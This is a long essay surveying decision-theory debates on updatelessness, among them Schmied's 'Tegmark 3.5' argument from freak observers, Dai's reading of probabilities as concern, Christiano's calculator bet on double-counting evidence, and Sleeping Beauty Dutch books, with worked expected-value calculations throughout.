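Schmied calls the whole collection "Tegmark 3.5", after the physicist Max Tegmark. In *Is “the theory of everything” merely the ultimate ensemble theory?* (1997), Tegmark postulated that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. The collection of all such structures is level IV in his later ranking of multiverses. Level I consists of regions of our own universe too distant to observe, level II of the separate bubbles that some cosmologists think inflation produces, and level III of the branches in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Schmied's collection lies between levels III and IV. It contains every universe that, for all the agent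 can tell, could hold a freak observer with the agent's experience, whether or not it does. Some of these universes may be logically impossible in ways the agent cannot detect.

Schmied claims only that each universe has a measure above zero, where a measure is a weight for how much that universe counts. He leaves open how large each measure is.

### Blackmail with a measure

The agent that has just received the threat may be in the situation it seems to be in. But there are also universes almost exactly like this one in which Omega predicted a refusal and sent no threat. In those universes, an ordinary version of the agent lives undisturbed on Earth, and the agent making the choice is a freak observer somewhere else, whose experience of blackmail is false. Refusing gives the agent evidence that its counterpart on Earth is the sort of person who refuses, and that Omega therefore left the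 counterpart alone.

The counterpart saves $100 and has a future to spend it in, but the agent making the choice gains nothing by refusing. If it is a freak observer, its experience is about to end, and if it is not, refusing will bring exposure. It cannot be the counterpart either, because the counterpart never experiences being threatened. Schmied therefore requires that the agent care about other versions of itself and not be "indexically selfish". An agent that cares only about the observer now choosing should pay, however many universes exist. The argument thus needs a premise about what matters as well as one about what exists.

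The verdict also depends on the measure. Schmied gives no figures, but the numbers from the earlier version of the case can illustrate the point. Let r be the prior measure of the no-threat universes divided by that of the threat universes. Since Omega is right 99% of the time, a refusal is 99 times as probable in a no-threat universe as in a threat universe. For a payment it is the other way round. The expected losses are therefore

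refusing: $1,000 / (1 + 99r)

paying: $9,900 / (99 + r).

If r is 1, refusing costs $10 on average and paying costs $99, the same as for a fully updateless agent. If r is 0.01, refusing costs about $503 and paying costs $100. The two costs are equal when r is about one eleventh. As r approaches zero, the cost of refusing approaches $1,000 and the cost of paying approaches $100, so the agent pays, as an ordinary updating agent would.

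Schmied says an agent will refuse as long as the no-threat universes do not have much less prior measure than the others. He finds this condition plausible under a caring measure and under a simplicity prior, which gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. A universe in which Omega predicts refusal need not be harder to describe than one in which he predicts payment.

Schmied calls this approach "metaphysics-first decision theory". Its practitioners disagree about the measure, not about the rule for choosing. If one agent sets r at one half and another sets it at one in a million, the first refuses and the second pays, though both maximise expected utility in the same way. He acknowledges that defenders of FDT often dislike this approach because it makes their answer depend entirely on the measure. The approach is attractive because it explains where intermediate degrees of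 updatelessness could come from, since a universe can have any share of the measure, from none to all.

### How much weight the doubt can carry

Critics in the comments pointed out that a probability can be above zero and still too small to affect any decision anyone will ever make. One of them imagined a number between 0 and 1 whose digits record every possible computer program running on every possible input. Those digits include every computable person many times over, but the commenter was not at all concerned about this. Schmied answered that this is the measure question, which he leaves open.

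That answer is enough for Tegmark 3.5, which requires only that the measure be above zero, but not for the application to blackmail, where r must be above about one eleventh. Suppose the two kinds of universe start with equal measure, but a no-threat universe has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing a freak observer with exactly this experience, while a threat universe is certain to contain an ordinary agent on Earth who has it. An agent that updates in the usual way multiplies r by a trillionth and pays. To keep r at 1, it must ignore how rare this experience is in no-threat universes, which means it has already set aside the evidence of the threat.

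Schmied's calculation does that, because it uses the prior measure. Since the agent might be a freak observer, updating cannot rule out the no-threat universes entirely, but it still leaves them with less weight than they had before. But if both kinds of universe are so large that each is sure to contain freak copies of the agent, the threat rules out neither, and its strength as evidence depends on how one counts observers.

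A related objection is that even the briefest coherent experience may take longer than a moment. If so, a momentary arrangement of matter has no experiences, and anyone having an experience cannot be such an arrangement. Schmied replied that some freak observers hold together for longer by coincidence. A commenter noted that these must be relatively few, because each additional moment requires another coincidence. If each moment has one chance in a thousand, three in a row have one in a billion. A momentary observer could have false memories of a long train of thought, so the objection depends on whether a single experience takes time, not on how long it takes to think about blackmail. If experience does take time, the probability of being a freak observer is even smaller, though still above zero.

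### Cognitive instability

Schmied says the probability may be quite high, and some theories would make it so. For example, the philosopher Nevin Climenhaga argues in a comment reproduced in *Highlights From The Comments On Tegmark's Mathematical Universe* that Tegmark's multiverse predicts that most observers would be Boltzmann brains. But a high probability faces an objection that the physicist Sean Carroll calls "cognitive instability".

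Suppose our best physics implies that nearly everyone with my present experience is a Boltzmann brain. I should then conclude that I probably am one. But in that case my memories of telescopes, textbooks and other physicists are accidents, and I have no reason to believe the physics that led me to the conclusion. If I give up the physics, I have no particular reason to think I'm a Boltzmann brain, so I trust my memories again, accept the physics again, and conclude again that I'm probably a Boltzmann brain. Carroll takes this as a reason to reject cosmological models in which Boltzmann brains dominate.

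Schmied thinks the instability is real but that Carroll draws the wrong lesson from it. He argues that evidence should never lead someone to a belief that is inconsistent with that evidence, so anyone caught in the loop must have made a mistake at the start. The mistake, he says, was being certain that their perceptions were accurate. Someone who had allowed for error all along would not have needed Boltzmann brains as a reminder that perceptions can be wrong. One commenter doubted that we are entitled to an epistemology without such problems, since mathematical logic also forces an unwelcome choice between strength, consistency and completeness.

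Schmied's reply works for the mere possibility that we are freak observers, because he infers it from the limits of what anyone can rule out, not from any discovery in physics. Giving that possibility a high probability needs further support, and if the support comes from cosmology, Carroll's loop returns. A simplicity prior or a caring measure avoids the loop because neither depends on observations, but then the conclusion depends mostly on the prior or the measure and little on the freak observers. Schmied accepts that the instability is a useful test for proposed measures, but suggests that it might count less against arguments that we live in a simulation than against arguments that we are freak observers.

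Schmied originally also concluded that fully justifying updatelessness, including about logic, would require going as far as Tegmark 3.5. People know about multiverses of levels I to III only through physics, so he argued that freak observers in those multiverses could not justify doubts about logical facts, such as a digit of pi. In a later edit, he called this point wrong because of an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that an agent that updates in a large world counts its evidence twice. He now thinks the lower levels would be enough. He has also given up his claim that cooperation with distant agents requires updatelessness, and he no longer endorses some of his wording about logical doubt.

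On his account, Tegmark 3.5 is needed only to make updatelessness work in small worlds, which Christiano's assumptions exclude. Small worlds are hard cases for Tegmark 3.5. A universe too small to hold other copies of the agent offers few chances for a freak copy to form. In the blackmail case, Schmied relies on near-duplicates of such a universe, but these are just as small, so an agent that updates will give them very little weight.

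### Acting as if something exists

Other critics rejected the final step, from acting as if these universes exist to believing that they do. One commenter noted that people who do not care about other universes could treat them as nonexistent when making decisions, without seriously claiming that they don't exist. "Exist" can also refer to an objective fact that we have no way to discover. And things can exist without influencing each other, like fully separated branches of a quantum multiverse. The point about influence is weaker against an EDT agent, which needs only evidence about the other universe.

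Schmied calls his notion of existence deflationary and pragmatic. He argues that if we always act so as to affect these universes, they are real to us for all practical purposes, and he asks what else existence could mean.

One answer is that a homeowner who buys fire insurance gives some probability to a fire without believing that the house is slightly on fire. The blackmailed agent can likewise give some probability to the hypothesis that a no-threat universe is the real one without believing that it exists to some degree. Schmied sees little difference between the two attitudes because they can lead to the same number in a single calculation of expected utility.

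The difference between the two attitudes matters once the agent gets evidence. The threat is evidence against a no-threat universe if that universe is only one hypothesis about what is real, but not if it exists alongside the universe the agent sees. Only the second attitude gives the agent a reason to keep the prior weights without adopting a special rule of choice. Schmied's argument begins with something the agent can't rule out, which supports the first attitude. Someone who accepts Tegmark's postulate that all mathematical structures exist already has the second. But someone persuaded only by the argument from freak observers must still decide how far the threat should lower the weight of the no-threat universes, which is the question about updating that Schmied wanted to replace.

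## The case for a question about what matters

Receiving a threat gives an agent evidence about which universe is real, but no obvious reason to care less about the others. If the branch weight w measures how much the agent cares about a branch, the agent can believe everything its evidence supports and still refuse the blackmailer, because it cares what happens in universes where it received no threat. In that case, how updateless the agent should be depends on its values.

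### Two copies and a button

Suppose someone splits an agent into two copies, A and B, who will live in separate but otherwise identical worlds. Each copy has a button. If A presses, A loses $1 and B gains $2. If B presses, nothing happens. Neither copy knows yet which one it is.

An EDT agent presses even if it is entirely selfish. Its copy will do whatever it does, so if it presses, it has an even chance of being B and gaining $2 and an even chance of being A and losing $1:

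½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = $0.50.

A selfish CDT agent doesn't press, because pressing can only cost it money. Any gain would come from the other copy pressing, which the agent doesn't cause.

Now each copy sees its letter. B's choice makes no difference, and A knows that pressing will cost it $1 and give B $2. Nobody doubts that both copies exist, and A isn't missing any relevant fact, so whether it presses depends only on how much it cares about B. Let k be the value A places on a dollar for B, as a fraction of the value it places on a dollar for itself. A presses if 2k is greater than 1, which means it cares more than half as much about B as about itself. If k is 1, A acts as though it had never seen its letter, and if k is 0, it acts as a selfish agent that updates.

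If both copies want only to increase total happiness, each presses the letter it sees. They can update fully on the letters, because neither letter changes what they want. In this case, being updateless amounts to caring about copies of oneself that have made different observations.

This also explains why a selfish agent would want to become updateless before seeing its letter. Almost any two people could gain by promising to value each other's welfare. A and B could agree on this unusually easily, since they start out identical and can both see what a fair deal would be. But if they never made the promise, a selfish A that keeps its dollar is no more mistaken than anyone else who declines to help a stranger.

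The same number k can describe counterfactual mugging. If the agent values a dollar in the heads branch at k times a dollar in its own, then, because the coin is fair, the branch weight is

w = k/(1 + k),

which is one half when k is 1 and zero when k is 0. Intermediate degrees of updatelessness are then no more mysterious than caring about a cousin less than about a sister. If Omega asks for $100 and offers only $101, a fully updateless agent still pays, but one that cares 2% less about the other branch keeps its money.

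### Versions that seem not to exist

B exists, but the person who would receive Omega's $10,000 seems not to, so someone could care about B and still see no reason to pay Omega. Whether you would help a recent copy of yourself that has had one different experience is therefore a separate question from whether you would help a version of yourself that most people would say does not exist.

| | Would help a version that seems not to exist | Would not help such a version |
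|---|---|---|
| **Would help a copy that has diverged** | Cares about all versions, as a fully updateless agent does | Cares about copies, but only those that exist in the ordinary sense |
| **Would not help a diverged copy** | Cares only about versions with some special link to itself | Cares only about itself, in the ordinary selfish way |

An agent can coherently answer yes to both questions, and a selfish agent could sensibly answer no to both. It is hard to think of why an agent would help the version that seems not to exist but ignore the copy that does, unless it has an unusual theory of personal identity.

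The common-sense answer is to help only the copy that exists. One objection is that this relies on a confused idea of existence. If Omega had tossed heads, it would have decided whether to pay by working out what the agent would do on tails. The absent agent's reasoning would then have settled who got the money, so it is unclear in what sense that agent would not exist. The common-sense answer survives this objection because a prediction about something can have real effects even if the thing isn't real. For example, an engineer can decide how thick to make a bridge's beam by working out what a very heavy lorry would do to the bridge, even if no such lorry is ever built.

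Transparent Newcomb is harder to describe in terms of concern. An agent that sees the million and leaves the $1,000 is $1,000 poorer, and its policy gives no money to a version that sees an empty box. Instead, the policy makes full-box versions more likely and empty-box versions less likely. An agent that leaves the $1,000 for the sake of other versions must therefore care about which versions exist, as well as how well each one does. Someone who cares a great deal about B might still not care about which versions exist, and it is unclear whether a selfish agent should be updateless here.

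### L-zombies

Some writers on LessWrong use the term "l-zombie", or logical philosophical zombie, for a person who could have existed but doesn't. An l-zombie is a computation that would produce a human being's thoughts if anyone ran it, but that nobody runs. Assuming computations have experiences only when something physical runs them, an l-zombie has none. But if someone did run it, it would insist that it was conscious and therefore existed.

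L-zombies matter in a version of counterfactual mugging where the argument from commitment doesn't easily apply. Omega tossed a coin a million years ago. If it had landed heads, Omega would have turned the sky green, and would now pay $10,000 to anyone whose blue-sky version it predicted would hand over $100. The coin landed tails, so the sky is blue and Omega asks for the $100. Everyone alive has always been able to see that the sky is blue, so nobody's earlier self ever had a reason to commit to paying.

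The argument for paying anyway is that if the coin had landed heads, the versions of us who see a blue sky would have been l-zombies, and Omega's prediction of their choice would have decided whether real people received $10,000. If those l-zombies concluded from seeing a blue sky that they existed, and therefore that the coin had landed tails, they would refuse to pay and the real people would not receive the money. We reason exactly as they would, so we can't arrange for only those who exist to reason this way.

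Someone who is sure she exists can accept all of this and still keep her $100, because no l-zombie has in fact made anyone worse off. The argument is a reason for her to give up the money only if she doubts that she exists, or if she cares what would have happened had the sky been green.

It does suggest that an agent can use one set of weights for belief and another for choice. The belief "I think, therefore I exist" is usually harmless, because it is true whenever anyone actually thinks it. It causes trouble only in the rare cases where an l-zombie's decision would affect real events. An agent could therefore believe that the coin landed tails, pay Omega, and reasonably be sorry to lose the money.

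One could go further and give existence less significance altogether. If some extra ingredient made certain computations real, people in a universe without it would still say and do exactly what we do, and would claim the same evidence for having it. What counts as "really existing" might then depend partly on what we care about. In *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, Schmied quotes Christiano, who is unsure whether he is thinking about worlds that don't exist, or whether he himself doesn't exist and someone in a real world is thinking about him.

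### Probability times concern

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Wei Dai treats probabilities as weights on possible histories of the world and asks what the weights mean. If only one world is real, they could be beliefs about which one it is. If all possible worlds are real, they could be beliefs about which one the agent is in. They could also measure how real each world is (some people call this "reality fluid") or how much the agent cares about each world.

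Dai thinks the weights are arbitrary on all these readings. A prior is supposed to represent total ignorance, but any particular set of weights contains information. For example, which worlds a simplicity prior favours depends on the programming language used to describe them, and an agent that has observed nothing can't know which language to use. Saying that evolution gave us a sensible prior raises the same problem, because evolution would have needed a prior of its own. He leans towards reading the weights as concern because people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

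This reading is possible because decision theory multiplies probabilities by utilities, and only the product affects the choice. Suppose that Ann and Ben can each help either one person in a simple world or three people in a complicated one. Ann thinks that only one of the worlds is real. She gives the simple world a probability of 80% and cares about everyone equally, so she compares

0.8 × 1 = 0.8 with 0.2 × 3 = 0.6

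and helps the one person. Ben is certain that both worlds are real, but he gives a weight of 0.8 to each person in the simple world and 0.2 to each person in the complicated one. His sums are the same as Ann's. Both would switch if they could help more than four people in the complicated world, so nobody could tell from these choices who has the beliefs and who has the preferences.

The general rule is simple. Write p(w) for the probability of world w and u(a, w) for the utility of act a there. For any positive number c(w),

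p(w) × u(a, w) = [p(w) × c(w)] × [u(a, w)/c(w)].

One can therefore make a world more probable and its outcomes less important by the same factor without changing any expected utility. The new probabilities may need rescaling to sum to one, but that doesn't affect which act is best.

Ann and Ben can make different choices once they learn which world they are in. Suppose both discover that they are in the complicated world, but a predictor will help people in the simple world if it expects Ann and Ben to make a small sacrifice. If Ann updates, she thinks the simple world isn't real and sees no point in the sacrifice. Ben already believed that both worlds were real, so finding out which one he is in gives him no reason to stop caring about the other.

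In ordinary life, Ben's response to an observation makes no difference in worlds where he doesn't make that observation, so he behaves just like someone who updates. Dai therefore regards Bayesian updating as an approximation to UDT that works in most situations.

### Looking for a neutral prize

One could try to separate probability from concern by offering bets on a prize that is worth the same in every world. David Matolcsi looks for such a prize in *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026), which builds on work by Wei Dai, Christiano, Garrabrant and others. Money doesn't work because its value differs between worlds. Someone may think hyperinflation quite likely and still turn down a bet that pays $10 if it happens, because they expect $10 to be worth very little in that case.

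Pieces of chocolate hold their value better, but they fail in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and make her forget each waking. Whenever she wakes, she can choose to have a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads, or to have one if a random number generator gives a number below p. Her probability of heads is the p at which she is indifferent between the two.

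If she thinks that eating two pieces and forgetting both is twice as good as eating and forgetting one, she is indifferent when p is one third. But she might think that a second identical, forgotten experience adds nothing. Choosing heads then gives her the experience with probability one half. Choosing the generator gives it to her with probability p after heads, and with probability 1 − (1 − p)² after tails, when she has two chances. She is indifferent when

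½p + ½[1 − (1 − p)²] = ½,

which makes p about 0.382. Her supposed probability therefore depends on how she values repeated experiences.

Matolcsi's best candidate is a happy planet that appears somewhere far away, unaffected by events on Earth. This works for questions about rain or inflation, but not for the question of whether we live in a simulation, because someone has to decide whether the planet appears inside or outside the simulation. He concludes that for such questions we should stop asking for probabilities and ask which act has the best consequences across possible worlds. On this view, someone who takes an umbrella helps the versions of himself who will face rain and inconveniences the others.

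A commenter objected that winning hypothetical bets and measuring how likely something is are different ideas, even when they yield the same number. That seems right, because Ann and Ben start out making the same choices, but only Ann has a belief about which world is real, and that belief could turn out to be wrong.

### Updating as indifference

If weights can express concern, perhaps updating is itself a change in concern. An agent that updates might not care what happens in worlds where it doesn't exist, meaning worlds where no version of it is having its present experience. An agent without that concern refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, just as an agent that updates does.

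But indifference and updating differ when the agent's policy affects whether it exists. In transparent Newcomb, an EDT agent that updates takes both boxes. Suppose that another agent doesn't update, but counts every outcome in which it fails to see the million as worth zero. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, its policies are worth

leaving the $1,000: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

taking both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $10,010.

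The agent leaves the $1,000. But if it thought that not existing was as good as having $1 million, leaving the $1,000 would be worth $1,000,000 and taking both would be worth $1,000,010, so it would take both. An agent that updates never has to put a value on not existing, so updating must involve more than indifference.

Another case suggests that neither is a good guide. An agent wakes in the distant future, and Omega hands it a button that costs $100 to press and has no other effect. Omega explains that it hands over the button only if humanity has flourished and Omega predicted that the agent would press, or if humanity has died out and Omega predicted that the agent wouldn't. The prior gives each fate a probability of one half whatever the agent does, so the best policy is not to press.

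If Omega is right 99% of the time, an EDT agent that updates on holding the button assigns a 99% probability to humanity having flourished if it presses, and 1% if it doesn't. So it presses, as though it could save humanity by spending $100. The indifferent agent also presses, because it cares only about worlds where it holds the button, and pressing means that humanity has flourished in most of them. This would be the right choice for someone with those preferences, but that person would have to be unmoved by the fate of humanity in a world that was identical to this one until Omega kept the button a few seconds ago.

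A more plausible agent keeps the concern for others that it had in its prior, while its concern for itself narrows as it makes observations. It doesn't press the button, because it still cares about humanity's fate in worlds where it never receives a button. It may still refuse to pay Omega, and it may pay a blackmailer whose threat would harm only the agent. How updateless it is therefore depends on who would benefit.

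### Where selfishness comes from

Values that refer to "me", "here" or "now" are called indexical, and selfishness is the usual example. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai asks how one could build an agent with such values. The agent's utility could depend on its own perceptions, as in AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learning agent. Its designers could instead give it fixed values that include a detailed description of the agent. Or it could start out caring about everyone and, with each observation, stop caring about anyone who hadn't made the same observation.

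Agents that value their own perceptions, or that narrow what they care about as they make observations, refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, even though beforehand they would have wanted to change themselves so that they paid. An agent with a fixed description of itself avoids this conflict, but no human is born with one.

Dai gives a simpler example in the comments, with no predictor and no unrealised branch. An egoist is about to be copied. One copy will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Beforehand, the egoist has an even chance of becoming either copy, so it wants the chooser to give the other copy two units. But if the chooser is still an egoist of the same kind, it will take the one unit.

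One commenter suggested that selfishness doesn't need a detailed description, because a brain can point to itself, just as the same memory address picks out different data on different computers. This may explain how humans can be selfish, but it doesn't help the egoist. After the copying, the same pointer picks out two different people, and the egoist had reason beforehand to care about both.

Dai sees several ways to respond. An AI whose concern had narrowed would freeze its values at that point, since that would serve them best. A human might instead decide that the narrowing had been a mistake and return to her earlier values. If she returned to the values she had before her first observation, she would no longer be selfish at all. Or she might let her values keep changing and accept the inconsistency. Dai doesn't know which response is right.

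This resembles the problem of choosing a date for an imagined commitment. A woman of forty might resolve to keep the concerns she has today. Later she might think that at fifteen she would have resolved to keep the concerns she had then, and that the only reason not to honour that resolution is that she happened not to know about the issue at the time. A defender of updating can answer that the girl wanted something different and the woman isn't bound by it. If updatelessness is a matter of values, the woman and the defender disagree about whose values should count, and showing that one policy has a higher expected payoff under some prior won't settle it.

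### Caring about what is not real

Some people say they don't care what happens in possible worlds other than the actual one. If that is true of them, and no copy of them exists elsewhere, they should keep their $100. One reply is that anyone who expects to meet Omega should want her future self to care about the other branch, but this only gives her a reason to acquire that concern in advance.

Schmied doubts that anyone cares about alternate realities without believing in them. In a footnote to *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, he grants that one could justify refusing the blackmailer by caring about alternate realities without claiming that they are real. He calls this "just a formal trick", because he thinks people wouldn't care about something unless they believed at gut level that it was real in some way. Wei Dai's first post on UDT allowed for such concern, so the two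 disagree about what one can care about.

A possible counterexample involves the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. Suppose researchers run it for so long that creatures evolve in it, build a civilisation and come close to destroying themselves. Someone who has followed the project hopes they survive. Even after she hears that the researchers have switched the computer off, she hopes that the rules, if followed further, would lead to long and happy lives. Her hope would be weaker if the rules took millions of bits to write down. She cares about mathematical worlds in proportion to their simplicity, whether or not any of them exist.

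I can imagine having that hope, but it is weak evidence of the concern an updateless agent needs. I could have the hope without giving anything up, but paying Omega would take $100 that could go to people who certainly exist. Schmied could also say that anyone who worries about the creatures after the computer is off has begun to think of them as real.

Belief and concern are hard to separate in everyday selfishness too. A commenter on *Where do selfish values come from?* asked whether our values are selfish, or whether we act on a false assumption that other people's experiences aren't real in the way ours are. The commenter suspected that deciding which description fits would require a moral judgement, even with detailed results from neuroscience.

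### What belief would lose

In the comments on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, a critic objected that if all probabilities only measure how much we care about different worlds, a creationist and a scientist differ only in taste. And if there is no fact about which world is real, it is unclear why we shouldn't care only about worlds where everything turns out well.

Dai answered that people can't choose their values at will, any more than they can make themselves happy by assigning infinite utility to everything. He asked whether the critic, given conclusive proof that all possible worlds are real, would put all his money into lottery tickets. If not, he already cares more about orderly worlds than about ones where he happens to win. The critic had pointed out that wishful thinking hadn't worked for him in the past, but there are possible worlds where wishing fails until today and works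 from tomorrow. His memories can't rule those out, so he too needs a reason to give them little weight.

This shows why someone with ordinary values wouldn't indulge in wishful thinking, but it doesn't show that someone with different values would be mistaken. Matolcsi's *Probabilities are not the right concept* gives the example of a man who thinks there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is standing in the next room. Most of us want to say that he is wrong, not merely that he cares especially about worlds with Bigfoot next door.

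Experiments would also lose some of their force. If two groups of physicists expect different results from a new collider because they favour different priors, the result would normally count against one of them. But if their priors only express how much they care about different worlds, the losing group can say that it has turned out to live in a world it cared about less, and that it never predicted a different result. The same reply could protect almost any theory. Someone who insists that a teapot orbits between Mars and Jupiter could say he cares most about the copies of himself whose solar systems contain one.

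Weights that make sense as probabilities also don't always make sense as measures of how much to care. Under a typical simplicity prior, each extra bit in the shortest description of a world halves its weight. Suppose a world is exactly like ours except for one strange event, such as purple pumpkins falling from the sky, which takes 100 extra bits to describe. Its weight is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times smaller than ours. It is reasonable to be that confident that no pumpkins will fall. But the people in that world have the same joys and pains as we do, and it would be odd to care about them 10³⁰ times less because of the pumpkins.

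A defender can say that she does care about everyone equally, because she gives equal weight to every infinite string of bits that could be fed into a universal computer. The computer ignores whatever follows a program, so a program of n bits takes up 1/2ⁿ of the strings. Simple worlds have shorter programs, so more strings generate them. But this answer depends on the choice of computer, and on counting strings as if each one created another set of people. Either these are additional people, in which case she has made a claim about what exists, or they aren't, and she still cares less about the people under the pumpkins.

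A more modest view avoids most of these problems. An agent can keep ordinary probabilities for questions of fact and let its values determine only how much it cares about other versions of itself. That is enough for A to press the button for B, since B exists, but it is enough for paying Omega only if someone somewhere saw the coin land heads.

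## Whether many copies in a large world settle the matter

In a large world, some copies of the agent actually see heads. Suppose Omega plays its game with many copies, tossing a separate coin for each, and the agent cares equally about all of them. If the agent pays, so does every other copy that saw tails. Those copies lose $100 each, and the roughly equal number that saw heads gain $10,000 each, for an average gain of about $4,950 per copy. Learning that its own coin landed tails doesn't change how many copies saw heads, so an ordinary EDT agent with these values pays, even though it updates.

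This works because each coin's outcome is a local fact, which differs from copy to copy. Other facts are global, such as whether a mathematical statement is true, and these are the same for every copy. An EDT agent in a large world can accept very bad bets when it updates on evidence about a global fact.

### The calculator bet

In Paul Christiano's example, which DiGiovanni discusses in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, an agent gives a probability of 50% to a mathematical statement X that it can't check by hand. It then consults a calculator that is right 99% of the time and errs at random, and the calculator shows "true". Someone offers the agent a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if X is false.

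An agent that thinks only of its own money expects

0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01,

so it refuses. Now suppose that N copies of the agent consult their own calculators, that those who see "true" receive the same offer, and that the agent cares about their total winnings. If X is true, 0.99N copies see "true" and can win $1 each. If X is false, 0.01N copies see "true" and can lose $1,000 each, or 10N dollars in all. An EDT agent assumes that every copy with its evidence will do what it does. Having updated to 99%, it values accepting at

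0.99 × 0.99N − 0.01 × 10N ≈ +0.88N dollars,

and takes the bet. By the prior, the same policy is worth

0.5 × 0.99N − 0.5 × 10N ≈ −4.5N dollars.

With a million copies, the agent expects to gain about $880,000 from a policy that was worth minus $4.5 million before anyone looked at a calculator.

The calculator's answer favours X by 99 to 1, and the agent uses this evidence twice. It first raises the probability of X from 50% to 99%, then counts 99 times as many bettors if X is true as if X is false. Since 99 × 99 is 9,801, it would risk up to $9,801 to win $1, as though it were 99.99% sure of X. Judged by the prior, it should risk no more than $99, as one would expect with a calculator that is right 99% of the time.

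The result needs four assumptions:

- The agent has impartial values. If it cared only about its own money, it would count one bettor whether X was true or false.
- The world is large, so many copies face the same decision.
- The agent handles logical uncertainty like empirical uncertainty. It gives X a probability, although X is either necessarily true or necessarily false, and treats the calculator's answer like any other observation.
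- The agent updates first and then compares acts using its new probabilities.

Christiano gives up the last of these. An EDT agent with impartial values has to count the copies, because it cares about them and knows they act as it does. But he sees no good argument for using updated beliefs in the calculation. The usual arguments for updating are about how to bet, and an EDT agent that starts from its prior already bets at the right odds. He thinks updating describes something that happens within the calculation, so it's a mistake to update beforehand.

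Others have found that counting the copies once can be enough. According to *CDT EDT UDT*, a CDT agent that updates by SIA, and so counts copies when it forms its beliefs, can behave like a UDT agent. Caspar Oesterheld found a matching result for EDT with SSA, where the agent counts copies when it values its acts. A commenter on DiGiovanni's essay compares this to mixing purple paint, where you can add the red before or after the blue, but you won't get purple if you add it both times.

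### Worlds that the evidence cannot exclude

An EDT agent can also avoid counting twice if it updates by minimal SSA, the version that excludes only worlds where nobody has its exact evidence. In a large world some calculators show "true" whether or not X is true, so the agent excludes nothing and leaves X at 50%. EDT then counts the copies, which gives the bet an expected value of −4.5N dollars. The agent therefore behaves like an updateless agent, although it still updates. Its beliefs are odd, though, because after seeing a reliable calculator show "true" it thinks X no more likely than before, yet it would risk $99 to win $1 on X.

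If a single coin is tossed for the whole universe, whether an agent pays can depend on its rule for updating. Suppose Omega uses this coin to play counterfactual mugging with every copy, and one copy in a million misreads the result. Even if the coin landed heads, a few copies think they see tails, so a minimal-SSA agent that sees tails still gives heads a probability of one half, and pays. An agent that updates by SIA gives heads a probability of about one in a million, which reduces the expected prize to about one cent per copy, so the agent refuses. If nobody ever misread the coin, seeing tails would rule out heads under both rules, however many copies there were.

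In a small world, the agent in the calculator bet is alone. After it sees "true", accepting is worth −$9.01. Under the prior, accepting is worth −$4.505, half the loss, because the agent had an even chance of seeing "false" and receiving no offer. Both figures are negative, so it refuses whether or not it updates. Updating can still cost it money in transparent Newcomb or the blackmail case, but the loss there doesn't come from counting evidence twice.

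Schmied says the crux is what exists because of this difference between large and small worlds. He also sees a difficulty for anyone who wants to stop updating altogether. Our belief that the universe is large rests on physicists' observations. An agent that set aside all its evidence would lose those observations too, and would no longer know whether the double-counting argument applied to it. If it kept the physics and set aside everything else, it would be selectively updateless, which Schmied thinks makes no sense.

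In the calculator bet, however, an agent that uses its prior doesn't need to know how large the world is. Accepting is worth about −$4.50 per copy in a small world and in a large one. The agent that updates does need to know, and it has to be extremely sure. Suppose it gives probability q to a world with a million copies and otherwise thinks it is alone. Accepting is then worth

q × $880,100 − (1 − q) × $9.01,

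which is positive once q is above about one in 98,000. An impartial EDT agent that updates in this way will take the bet unless it is about 99.999% sure that it has no copies.

### The copies who would win

Some people think the agent is right to take the bet, because if X is true, accepting brings a dollar to 99% of the copies, and an agent that cares about the copies should count those dollars. On this view, the agent's choice affects how many copies bet along with it, which is separate from whether X is true.

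A commenter defends this view in *Lukas Finnveden's Shortform*, though Finnveden regards such bets as "dumb and surely-avoidable accounting errors". The commenter imagines one person with one calculator. Someone will then make N copies of her with 99% probability if the calculator is right and 1% probability if it is wrong. When she sees "true", she learns that X is probably true and that she probably has many copies. It seems right for her to use both facts and bet at 9,801 to 1.

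It is right, but her prior already supports the bet. Leaving out the cases where nobody copies her, which hardly matter when N is large, accepting is worth

0.5 × 0.99 × 0.99N − 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01N × 1,000 ≈ +0.44N dollars.

Her situation involves two separate chance events, the calculator's error and the copying. In Christiano's case, the calculators' errors are the only chance events, and the prior gives −4.5N. So the comparison doesn't justify using the same errors twice.

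A defender of the bet can give a better answer by denying that the prior should still guide an agent that has seen the calculator's answer. Some copies in a large world saw "false", but X has the same truth value everywhere. If X is true, the 10N dollars of losses don't occur anywhere. The agent has good evidence that X is true, so it can question why those losses should get a weight of one half.

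An agent can also update and still refuse the bet. Since X began at 50%, a copy that sees "false" faces the same choice with true and false swapped. If the agent thinks of itself as choosing for those copies too, it is deciding whether all the copies should bet on whatever their own calculators show. Then 99% of the copies win $1 and 1% lose $1,000 whether or not X is true, for a total of −9.01N dollars. Including copies whose evidence differs from the agent's own removes the double counting here, but in other cases it causes the trouble.

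### Conitzer's Dutch book

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. The philosopher Rachael Briggs described one for Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. The amounts below fit a general form of it that DiGiovanni gives. On Sunday, Beauty can accept a bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. Each time she wakes, she can accept another that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails.

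The Sunday bet is worth $1.50 to her. When she wakes, SIA gives tails a probability of two thirds, and as an EDT agent she expects to make the same choice at both wakings if the coin landed tails. She values accepting at

⅔ × $12 − ⅓ × $19 ≈ $1.67.

So she accepts every bet and loses $2 however the coin lands. If she had kept her credence in tails at one half, the waking bet would have been worth −$3.50 and she would have refused it.

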